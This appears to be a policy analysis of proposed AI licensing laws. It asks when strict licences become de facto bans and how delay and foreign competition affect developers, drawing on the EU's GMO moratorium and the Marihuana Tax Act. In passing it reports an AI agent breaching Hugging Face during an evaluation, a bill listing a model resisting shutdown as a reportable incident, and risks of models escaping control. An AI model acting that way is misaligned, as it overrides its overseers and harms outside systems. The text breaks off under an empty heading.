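# Strict AI licensing as a de facto ban, and its effect on competition between countries

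## What an AI licence is and who has proposed one

An AI licence is permission that a company must get from a public authority before it may lawfully build, release or run a given AI system. Governments have long licensed medicines, aircraft and banks in this way. Since 2023 researchers, legislators and some heads of AI companies have proposed licensing frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. They worry that such a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, and that a regulator who acts only after release will act too late. China already requires companies to get approval before they offer many AI services to the public. The United States has no licensing statute, though three proposals in Congress in December 2026 would each let the federal government block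 a dangerous model.

### How a licence differs from other rules

The defining feature of a licence is that the activity is unlawful until an authority approves it, so an official who does nothing has in effect refused. The frontier AI laws that American states have passed so far don't require approval, and a company that meets their duties can release a model without anyone's consent. The lawyer Jonathan Tam describes two of these laws in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The Illinois law adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. A bad audit may embarrass a company or give a prosecutor evidence, but the company can keep selling the model.

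Notification is a still lighter requirement. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity they had discovered, such as a model resisting shutdown (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). Registration only gives the authority a record of who is doing what. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay after someone has suffered harm, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand.

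Some proposed rules come close to licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework centred on a compulsory test before release, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The test would not amount to a licence, because CAISI could not block the model and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up.

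The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, goes further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This is a licence that the government has at most 60 days to decide on, whereas under an open-ended licence it could block a release indefinitely by not deciding.

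Emergency powers reverse the default, letting a developer carry on until an official finds grounds to order it to stop. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that defied an emergency order. A stop order can end a project as surely as the refusal of a licence can, but it delays only the developers who receive one, while every licence applicant has to wait.

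### The first proposals, 2023 to 2025

Licensing entered the American debate in earnest in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 others from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a fuller case. It argued that voluntary restraint by the industry would probably not be enough, because dangerous capabilities can appear in a model without warning, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly.

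Licensing was one of the remedies they considered. Another was a supervisory body that could punish companies for breaking safety standards. They were cautious about licensing, saying that a government might license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI, and they warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

Sens. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called outright for a licensing regime under an independent oversight body in their 2023 framework, as published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal. It would have covered companies developing "sophisticated" general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have had to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023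 but is now far behind it, so the rule would by now cover many ordinary products.

The two senators proposed a narrower scheme in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days from enactment to start a testing programme for the largest models, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) on request. Developers could not deploy a model "unless and until" it met the programme's criteria, in the wording that PYMNTS gives, and violators would face daily fines. The bill does not use the word "licence", but it would create a release licence, which a developer needs before it may offer a trained model to users. The contents list from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn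 shows an evaluation programme of the same name in her draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* dates to March 2026.

### What a licence attaches to, and on what terms

Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal changed from licensing companies in their first text to licensing releases in their second. The clearest example of licensing companies is Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework modelled on bank charters that she has not yet introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, smaller companies would apply to a new federal authority, and every charter would need reapproval after ten years. High-risk systems would need separate federal approval before release.

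A development licence, by contrast, is required before a company may train a model. The case for requiring one grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. The agent was taking part in an internal evaluation and used a model that OpenAI had not released, so a release licence would not have prevented the breach.

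Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an outline for AI legislation on November 30, 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the legislation would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The outline also suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

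The proposals differ in what an applicant must show. The 2023 Senate framework would have required procedures, which any well-run company can set up. Jayapal's would require applicants to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities. The test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) falls between these two. Auditors would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a model that everyone agreed was somewhat dangerous could still pass. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised crimes or escape from control.

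The official's discretion in applying the test may matter as much as the test itself. A confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would leave very little discretion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm, on about the scale in the FRONTIER Act, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that such a law would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The objection has force, because an official who can already prove that a danger is imminent has found it late. But if the official has wide discretion, a developer cannot tell in advance what will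 satisfy the authority.

Finally, the rule needs a way to pick out the models it covers. Most drafts start from a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Both the 2025 Senate bill and the FRONTIER Act set it at 10^26 operations, an operation being a single step of arithmetic. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model that used a trillion parameters on every token would thus cross the line after about 17 trillion tokens:

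6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

With such a threshold, a company knows before it starts whether the law will apply. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues proposed it as an initial filter and noted that better data and new algorithms can produce equally capable models with less computation. As methods improve, some dangerous models will therefore fall below a fixed threshold, and as chips get cheaper, more ordinary developers will exceed it. The FRONTIER Act's July text addresses only the second problem, because the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Under the 2025 Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

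Bills can also set their thresholds in money. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. That exempts small firms, but also any system that its developer has not yet sold. The FRONTIER Act combines compute and money thresholds in tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold would have to provide transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework, registration and an annual audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would face the most demanding reviews.

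### The three federal proposals of 2026

By early December 2026 the American debate had narrowed to three proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on who would need permission, and for what.

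| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| What needs permission | Auditors need a licence; models do not | Release of an advanced model | No general licence, but models must meet federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
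| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The government, by withholding approval | Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |

Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the full sense. Schiff introduced it on December 3, according to an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. But the administration's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI security expressly disclaims mandatory licensing, though the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the order's "voluntary" framework already amounts to a licensing regime.

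The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that verify AI models, but not the developers that build them. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to correct it. The risk of losing its licence would give a verifier a motive to be strict, even without a binding federal safety standard. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the main rules, and large developers would generally have a year before they had to publish a framework and commission an audit.

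The SAFE AI Act would regulate development more than the other proposals. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release, so it would have covered the model in the Hugging Face breach. It would also let CAISI require companies to set and observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would be enough to prohibit fully automated AI research. Other drafts on the same subject would only require monitoring. For example, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

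A limit on the growth of AI capabilities differs from a licence. It is a form of what its supporters call pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI capabilities without stopping them. Inputs such as computation are easy to count, but capability has no agreed unit, so a regulator would have to choose one before it could cap its growth. The limit's strictness would depend almost entirely on the number CAISI picked, and a number near zero would halt progress as effectively as any ban.

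The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act would begin almost at once, but most of its other provisions would start only after 18 months. The sponsors were still seeking comments on the text in mid-November, according to a release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act has not moved beyond the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November. Trahan has since rewritten how the bill treats state laws, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. The new version's full text was still unpublished on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

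Bills that Congress has not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must start again in a new Congress that will be friendlier to them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are comfortable but well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and President Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) attributes his resistance to his view that AI is critical to global competition and the stock market.

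### The two claims against strict licensing

One objection to AI licensing is that a strict licence would work as a ban. Trump made a version of this objection in September 2026, writing that the kind of regulation AI leaders were requesting would, "if strongly implemented", drive their companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A licence becomes a de facto ban if it costs more than a model can earn, or depends on a test that no developer can pass, because developers then have no practical way to operate lawfully even though the law doesn't forbid the activity outright. By contrast, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar have proposed an explicit ban, which would permanently outlaw superintelligence.

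Critics' second claim is that a country that adopts such a licence alone will fall behind its rivals, above all China. Supporters of regulation share much of this worry. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A bill in the previous U.S. Congress, S. 5616, paired action on extreme risks with a duty to preserve the American industry's advantage over foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff also wants oversight that does not weaken the country's ability to compete with China. He describes the whole industry as caught in a collective action problem, in which whoever puts safety first risks falling behind. A federal statute could ease that problem among American companies by binding all of them at once, but critics base their claim on the fact that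 it would not bind a laboratory in Beijing.

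## When a licence requirement amounts to a ban

Every licence requirement stops someone, so a useful definition of a de facto ban has to exclude some licence requirements. A licence requirement is a de facto ban on an activity if no developer covered by the law can practically get permission in time to use it and at a cost it could recover, and if no lawful alternative would serve much the same purpose. Anyone who makes this claim has to name the activity, the developers and the period. For example, a rule might prevent the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but still let companies sell access to the same models over the internet.

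People often call three milder effects bans as well. A deterrent makes an activity less attractive, so some developers give up, but a determined one can still go ahead lawfully. A delay postpones the activity without preventing it. A partial ban prevents the activity only for some developers or some kinds of model. A delay can amount to a ban on a particular product if the wait outlasts the product's commercial life, even if its successors are licensed.

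### Five tests

A reader can check a licensing law against the definition with five questions.

1. Can any applicant meet the conditions? The best evidence is a developer that has met them. For a new law, it is a published test and an existing model that would pass it.
2. Does a decision arrive in useful time? The wait has to be compared with how long the product stays worth selling.
3. Can the applicant recover the cost? This includes fees, testing, staff and the income lost while waiting.
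4. Can anyone overturn a refusal? A court or appeal body needs power over an official who never answers as well as one who says no.
5. Does a lawful substitute remain? A developer might release a smaller model, or offer the same one to fewer customers.

A licence requirement amounts to a ban if applicants can't meet the conditions, get a decision in time or afford the cost. A lack of review doesn't create a ban by itself, since officials may still approve every application, but it leaves applicants with no way to challenge a ban that does arise. The availability of substitutes determines how much the ban covers.

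### Europe's halt on modified crops

The best-documented case of officials turning an approval law into a ban without amending it concerns genetically modified crops in the European Union. Wüger (2006) describes the procedure in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*. A company applied to one member state, which assessed the crop's risks. If another government or the European Commission objected and they could not settle the matter, the Commission drafted a decision, which national representatives could pass by a qualified majority. If they deadlocked, the Council of ministers had three months to decide, after which the Commission could approve the crop itself. The member state that received the application then gave its written consent. The law set no time limit on the whole process.

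The last approval under the old rules came in October 1998. In June 1999 environment ministers agreed to tighten the law, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified crops. A second group of governments declared that they intended to authorise nothing "until it is demonstrated that there is no adverse effect" on health or the environment (reproduced by Europaudvalget, the Danish parliament's European affairs committee). Sources close to the Council told the environmental news service edie that an official moratorium was not legally possible, but that new authorisations were very unlikely for about two years (*EU: Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations*).

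The five governments had enough votes to carry out their threat. Under the voting weights at the time, they held 30 of the Council's 87 votes. A qualified majority required 62, so the other ten governments, with 57, could not approve anything on their own. The Commission could have broken each deadlock but for years did not.

Applications stalled at every stage. Wüger describes governments repeatedly asking the same applicants for more information, and companies having to update their applications when the revised law took effect in October 2002. Some products passed the entire procedure, but the national authority still withheld its written consent.

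The United States, Canada and Argentina took the dispute to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. They argued that the EU had suspended its approval law in practice, but did not challenge the law itself. The EU denied suspending it. According to *European Communities* (2006), the WTO panel's report on the case, the EU argued that there had been delays at most, and that those must have ended when the revised law took effect.

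No document established a moratorium, so the panel had to infer one from conduct. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *First U.S. Submission* (2004) based the American case on the lack of any approval since October 1998 and on statements by Commission and national officials. Some officials had discussed the moratorium openly. In December 2000 the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said she did not expect governments to take a position on "the possible ending of the moratorium" until they had seen further proposals, according to a news story reproduced in GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. The United States also argued that, before the halt, every approval procedure under the 1990 law had finished in less than three years.

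The panel found that a moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel. According to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, the panel concluded that the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals through their actions and omissions. It called the moratorium "general" because it covered every pending application, and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it.

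A moratorium was not automatically unlawful. WTO rules on food safety and plant health require governments to complete approval procedures "without undue delay", which the panel read as forbidding an unjustifiable loss of time. According to Oliva and Zarrilli's *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (2007), the panel gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. A regulator could take the time it reasonably needed to decide with adequate confidence whether a product met its requirements. One modified potato had waited more than seven years, but the panel held that the complainants had not shown the delay to be undue.

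The panel rejected two possible justifications for the general halt. It did not accept that the old law was inadequate as a reason, because the EU could have attached the extra requirements it wanted as conditions on each approval. It also rejected the argument that developing science justified the halt. It accepted caution within reasonable limits, but a regulator could still reach a decision when the science was incomplete, and caution without limits would "swallow the discipline" of the rule. USTR's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2006) reports that the panel found undue delay in 24 of the 27 applications that the United States had listed.

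The EU lost on narrow grounds. The panel treated the moratorium as a decision about how to run a procedure, so it did not have to decide whether the risks of modified crops justified a halt. The American Society of International Law's commentary, *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, points out that the panel did not rule on the safety of the crops or on the approval law. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, a reading of the panel's interim report, argues that a moratorium could still be justifiable in some circumstances.

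By the definition above, the halt was a temporary de facto ban on new modified crops. It did not cover the dozen or so products already authorised. Six governments had separately banned some of those outright, and the panel found these bans unlawful too. The halt ended without a ruling. Scott's *Euro GM moratorium ends* reports that on May 19, 2004 the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn after national representatives and ministers had both deadlocked. The Commission had always had the power to break a deadlock. The WTO's decision recommended only that the EU correct the moratorium "if, and to the extent that" it still existed. It came in September 2006, more than two years after the approval, and a review that slow would be useless to the developer of an AI model.

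### A prohibitive tax and a remark about gun permits

In the European case officials blocked approvals that the law allowed, whereas the US Congress wrote the obstacle into the law itself with the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937. The Act did not forbid marijuana, but it required importers, growers, dealers and doctors to register and pay between $1 and $24 a year. It also taxed every transfer, at $1 an ounce if the recipient had registered and $100 an ounce if not. The higher rate was many times the price of the drug. Most states had already outlawed non-medical use, so a non-medical buyer in one of those states who applied to pay the tax would have been reporting their own crime.

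For these buyers the Act was a ban. Doctors could register for a small fee, but the paperwork and the risk of prosecution deterred many from prescribing the drug. For hemp farmers the Act worked as an ordinary licence, and during the Second World War the federal government urged them to register and plant more.

The Supreme Court upheld the Marihuana Tax Act's $100 tax in *United States v. Sanchez* (1950), reasoning that a tax remains valid even if it deters the activity taxed. The Court did not give defendants a defence until *Leary v. United States* (1969), when it ruled that the Act forced them to incriminate themselves. American courts thus enforced the tax for three decades while recognising that it was prohibitive, which shows that a law is not unlawful merely because it works as a ban.

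The law is different if the activity is a constitutional right. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that let officials refuse a permit to carry a handgun unless the applicant showed a special need. The Court did not generally object to permits that officials must issue to anyone who meets objective criteria. In footnote 9, however, it did not rule out challenges even to these schemes if "lengthy wait times" or "exorbitant fees" denied ordinary people their right to carry. This remark does not bind lower courts because it was not needed to decide the case, and it does not specify how long a wait or how high a fee would be too much.

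### Whether intent matters

A developer that cannot get a licence is in the same position whether the agency is hostile or understaffed, so the definition of a de facto ban does not include intent. Intent does help to predict how long an obstacle will last. Congress can fix a shortage of examiners by funding more of them, but extra staff would not have changed the position of the five European governments, which had announced that they would block approvals until they got a new law.

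Intent also affects how a court rules. The WTO panel excused long waits that served a genuine assessment and condemned those that did not, so the purpose of a delay could decide whether it was lawful. In *Sanchez*, by contrast, the tax's deterrent purpose did not make it invalid. In the *Bruen* footnote, the Court warned that officials can put any permit scheme to abusive ends, but both of its examples concern effects. An applicant could prove a two-year wait without proving anyone's motive.

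Critics can argue that an AI licensing proposal amounts to a ban without showing that its supporters secretly want one. Even if supporters sincerely want development to continue, a particular draft may not allow it.

### Three invented AI licences

The following three release licences are imaginary. Each applies to frontier models and charges a $2 million fee.

| | Lenient | Slow | Discretionary |
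|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Published tests that several current models pass | The same tests | The authority must find release "in the public interest" |
| Time to a decision | 60 days, then automatic approval | No deadline; 20 months in practice | No deadline; a few weeks at present |
| Review | A court can reverse a refusal | A court can reverse a refusal but cannot hurry a decision | None |
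| Substitute | Smaller models need no licence | Smaller models need no licence | None |

To compare the waits, suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $200 million a month at launch. Its earning power halves every six months as better models appear, whether or not it is on sale yet. If it reaches the market after a wait of *w* months, its total earnings in millions of dollars are about

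200 × (6 / ln 2) × 2^(−w/6) ≈ 1,730 × 2^(−w/6)

The model earns $1.73 billion if it is released at once. Under the lenient licence, its release is delayed by two months and it earns about $1.37 billion, which still covers its cost, so the licence deters development only mildly. Under the slow licence, it earns about $170 million, and no sensible company would build it. On these figures, the company loses money if the wait is longer than about five months.

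The slow licence has the same conditions as the lenient one, so a reader who looked only at its safety tests would miss the ban. The result assumes that rivals can offer customers something better during the wait, which makes the model lose value. If every competitor had to wait 20 months too, newer models would reach customers later, each model would keep its value for longer, and the slow licence might only delay the whole industry. If foreign models reach the same customers without waiting, the licence comes much closer to a ban on domestic models.

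The text of the discretionary licence is not enough to determine whether it amounts to a ban. The authority currently approves models within weeks, so the licence is not a ban now, but it could become one at any time without a vote or a published decision. Under Europe's crop law, much the same procedure led to approvals before October 1998, none for the next five years, and approvals again from 2004. Such a law has to be judged by the record of decisions: how many applications the authority has received and granted, how long they took, and what reasons it gave for not granting the rest.

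### Free speech and other limits on AI licensing

Bruen's footnote would help an American AI developer only if the Constitution protects what the developer does. The most likely source of that protection is the First Amendment, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) covers this question most fully. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with AI risk and consider licensing sound policy, so their list of its legal weaknesses is worth taking seriously.

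Mark and Scher distinguish between training algorithms and model weights. Training algorithms are likely protected speech, because engineers write and discuss them. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over whether an academic needed an export licence to publish encryption code. The courts sided with the academic on code that people read, but the appeals court did not extend protection to code meant only for a machine. Mark and Scher put model weights in the second category, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to communicate an idea. The Supreme Court has never settled whether software is protected speech.

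It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects the text that a model produces. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech. Eugene Volokh, another First Amendment scholar, stresses the rights of listeners, which have led the Supreme Court to protect even the speech of foreign propagandists. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect outputs as the speech of the model's users, without granting the model any rights.

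If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops speech before anyone has heard it. Courts almost never allow the classic form, an outright order not to publish, which requires the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium on AI development would come dangerously close to this form. They answer the free-speech objection by arguing that courts are more lenient towards a licensing scheme if it has four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify any refusal.

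Three of these safeguards closely match the tests for a de facto ban. The lenient licence would probably satisfy them, the slow one lacks a prompt decision, and the discretionary one lacks all of them. The Supreme Court has condemned permit laws that give officials unbridled discretion over speech. So where speech is at stake, the features that let a licence turn into a ban also make it easier to strike down.

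Most licensing proposals, including Mark and Scher's, require the developer to show that its model is safe, as drug and nuclear regulators require of their applicants. This could be a problem for supporters of licensing, because a court that insisted on all four safeguards might instead require the government to show that the model is dangerous. The safeguards are unnecessary if the court finds the scheme content-neutral, meaning that it regulates how a model behaves without regard to the ideas it expresses. The government then needs only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software as content-neutral, including limits on files for making untraceable guns, because the government was regulating what the code does.

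Critics can reply that a language model acts almost entirely by producing text, so a test of its conduct is a test of its speech. Training a model to pass can also change what it says on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher concede that a court might agree, at least about tests for biological weapons instructions, which involve filtering particular content. The rule would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few laws meet. They think this rule could meet it, because in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof of an imminent attack. By analogy, the government could act against AI-assisted biological weapons before anyone had built one. They are less confident about the risk of losing control of an AI system, which some judges may find too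 abstract.

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, finds that a comprehensive licensing system would almost certainly need a new statute. In theory, a president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial mobilisation, to reserve scarce chips for companies that met licensing conditions. The institute says this would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before, and thinks it unlikely. Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion from the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political importance.

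Under a statute, a development licence would be on safer constitutional ground than a release licence if courts agree that weights are not speech, though developers might still have a free-speech argument based on the algorithms used in training. The remaining objection is that refusing a licence deprives a company of property without due process. Mark and Scher consider this objection negligible, provided the law states what a developer is entitled to and from when. Congress could therefore set requirements so strict that nobody obtained a development licence, and American courts might well uphold them.

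## How cost, delay and uncertainty deter developers

Most proposed licences are less severe than that, and a well-run company could expect to get one eventually. Whether it builds the model depends on how much it could still earn after the wait and how much it must spend before it learns whether it will get the licence.

### The developer's calculation

Take a release licence, which a company can apply for only once it has a finished model. Let *V* be what the model would earn, after running costs, if the company could release it at once. As with the three invented licences, its value halves at a steady rate, here every *h* months, so after a delay of *T* months it is worth *V* × 2^(−*T*/*h*). The authority approves the release with probability *p*. The company has by then spent *K* on development and *C* on compliance, and it gets neither back if the authority refuses. A company that cares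 only about its average result goes ahead if

p × V × 2^(−T/h) > K + C

In this hypothetical example, a model is worth $10 billion at launch and loses half its value every six months. Development costs $3 billion, compliance costs $100 million, and the chance of approval is 90%.

| Wait | Expected earnings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.0 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 3 months | $6.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
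| 6 months | $4.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 9 months | $3.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| 12 months | $2.25 billion | −$0.85 billion |

Setting the two sides of the inequality equal gives the longest wait that the company can bear:

T = h × log₂(pV / (K + C)) = 6 × log₂(9 / 3.1) ≈ 9.2 months

Delay costs the company far more here than compliance does. The first month of waiting costs about $1 billion, so the compliance bill is equivalent to about three days' delay. Doubling the bill would shorten the break-even wait by only about eight days, though a fixed cost of that size could rule out a small firm. The chance of approval matters much more than the bill. If it fell from 90% to 50%, the company could bear a wait of only about four months.

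Unpredictable waits mainly deter developers that cannot afford one bad result. Suppose the company has an even chance of getting its decision at once or after 18 months. Its expected profit is about $2 billion, whereas a certain wait of nine months, the same on average, would leave almost nothing. The difference arises because a quick decision adds more profit than a slow one removes. But if the decision takes 18 months, the company earns $1.25 billion from an approved model that cost $3.1 billion. A company the size of Google could absorb that loss and try again, while a start-up with a single model might go bankrupt. Lenders would charge the start-up for that risk or refuse to lend.

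The calculation also changes once the company has trained the model, because the $3 billion is spent whether or not it applies for a licence. It will apply as long as expected earnings exceed the $100 million cost of compliance, and in this example they still would after a two-year wait. A regulator could therefore keep receiving applications for finished models well after the licence requirement had stopped companies from starting new ones.

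### When foreign rivals do not have to wait

As with the slow licence, a model keeps its value for longer if its rivals have to wait too. If every developer in the world faced the same 12-month wait, the company would lose little more than a year's return on its money. If foreign rivals with equally good models were exempt, it would lose three quarters of the model's value.

Many cases would fall between these two, because a country can require a release licence for every model offered to its users, wherever the developer is based. Foreign companies then have to wait before releasing a model in that country, but not elsewhere. The table below applies the same assumed figures to a 12-month wait, with a 10% annual return on money and, in the middle row, half of the model's value coming from sales at home.

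| Who else has to wait | Value left at release | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign rival | $2.5 billion | −$0.85 billion |
| Foreign rivals, in the home market only | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Every developer everywhere | $9.1 billion | $5.1 billion |

The middle row assumes that the authority can keep unlicensed foreign models out. It could probably block a paid service with a billing address, but it could hardly block an open-weight model that anyone can download. A development licence would not keep foreign models out, because it does not apply to companies that train their models abroad. If the foreign rivals are some months behind, however, a wait shorter than that gap harms the domestic company less than the top row implies.

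### How fast AI models age

The six-month half-life is an assumption, and no one publishes a measured figure for the commercial life of a frontier model. The nearest evidence concerns capability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept updated by the nonprofit evaluator METR, tracks how hard a task the best public models can do. METR hires skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the agent usually finishes them much faster.

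In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or every 89 days counting only models from 2024 onwards. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is longer than 89 days, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

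If the length of the tasks that AI models can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of 1.8 in three months and 10 in a year. A model whose licence took a year would go on sale beside models that could handle tasks ten times as long.

The trend holds up fairly well under re-analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

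A more serious doubt is whether METR's tidy tasks resemble real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares projections from the benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own research tasks. AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. At OpenAI, this task length also grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. Even so, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. A seven-month-old agent would therefore be a poor substitute for a new one.

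Customers also pay for more than capability. A company that uses a model to sort invoices may not care that a newer one can do a week of programming. The half-life could therefore be much longer than METR's doubling time. If it were 12 months, the company in the example could bear a wait of about 18 months, but if it were 3.6 months, it could bear only about five and a half. The half-life is the most important number in this calculation for a legislator deciding whether a six-month review is tolerable.

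### What a release licence leaves alone

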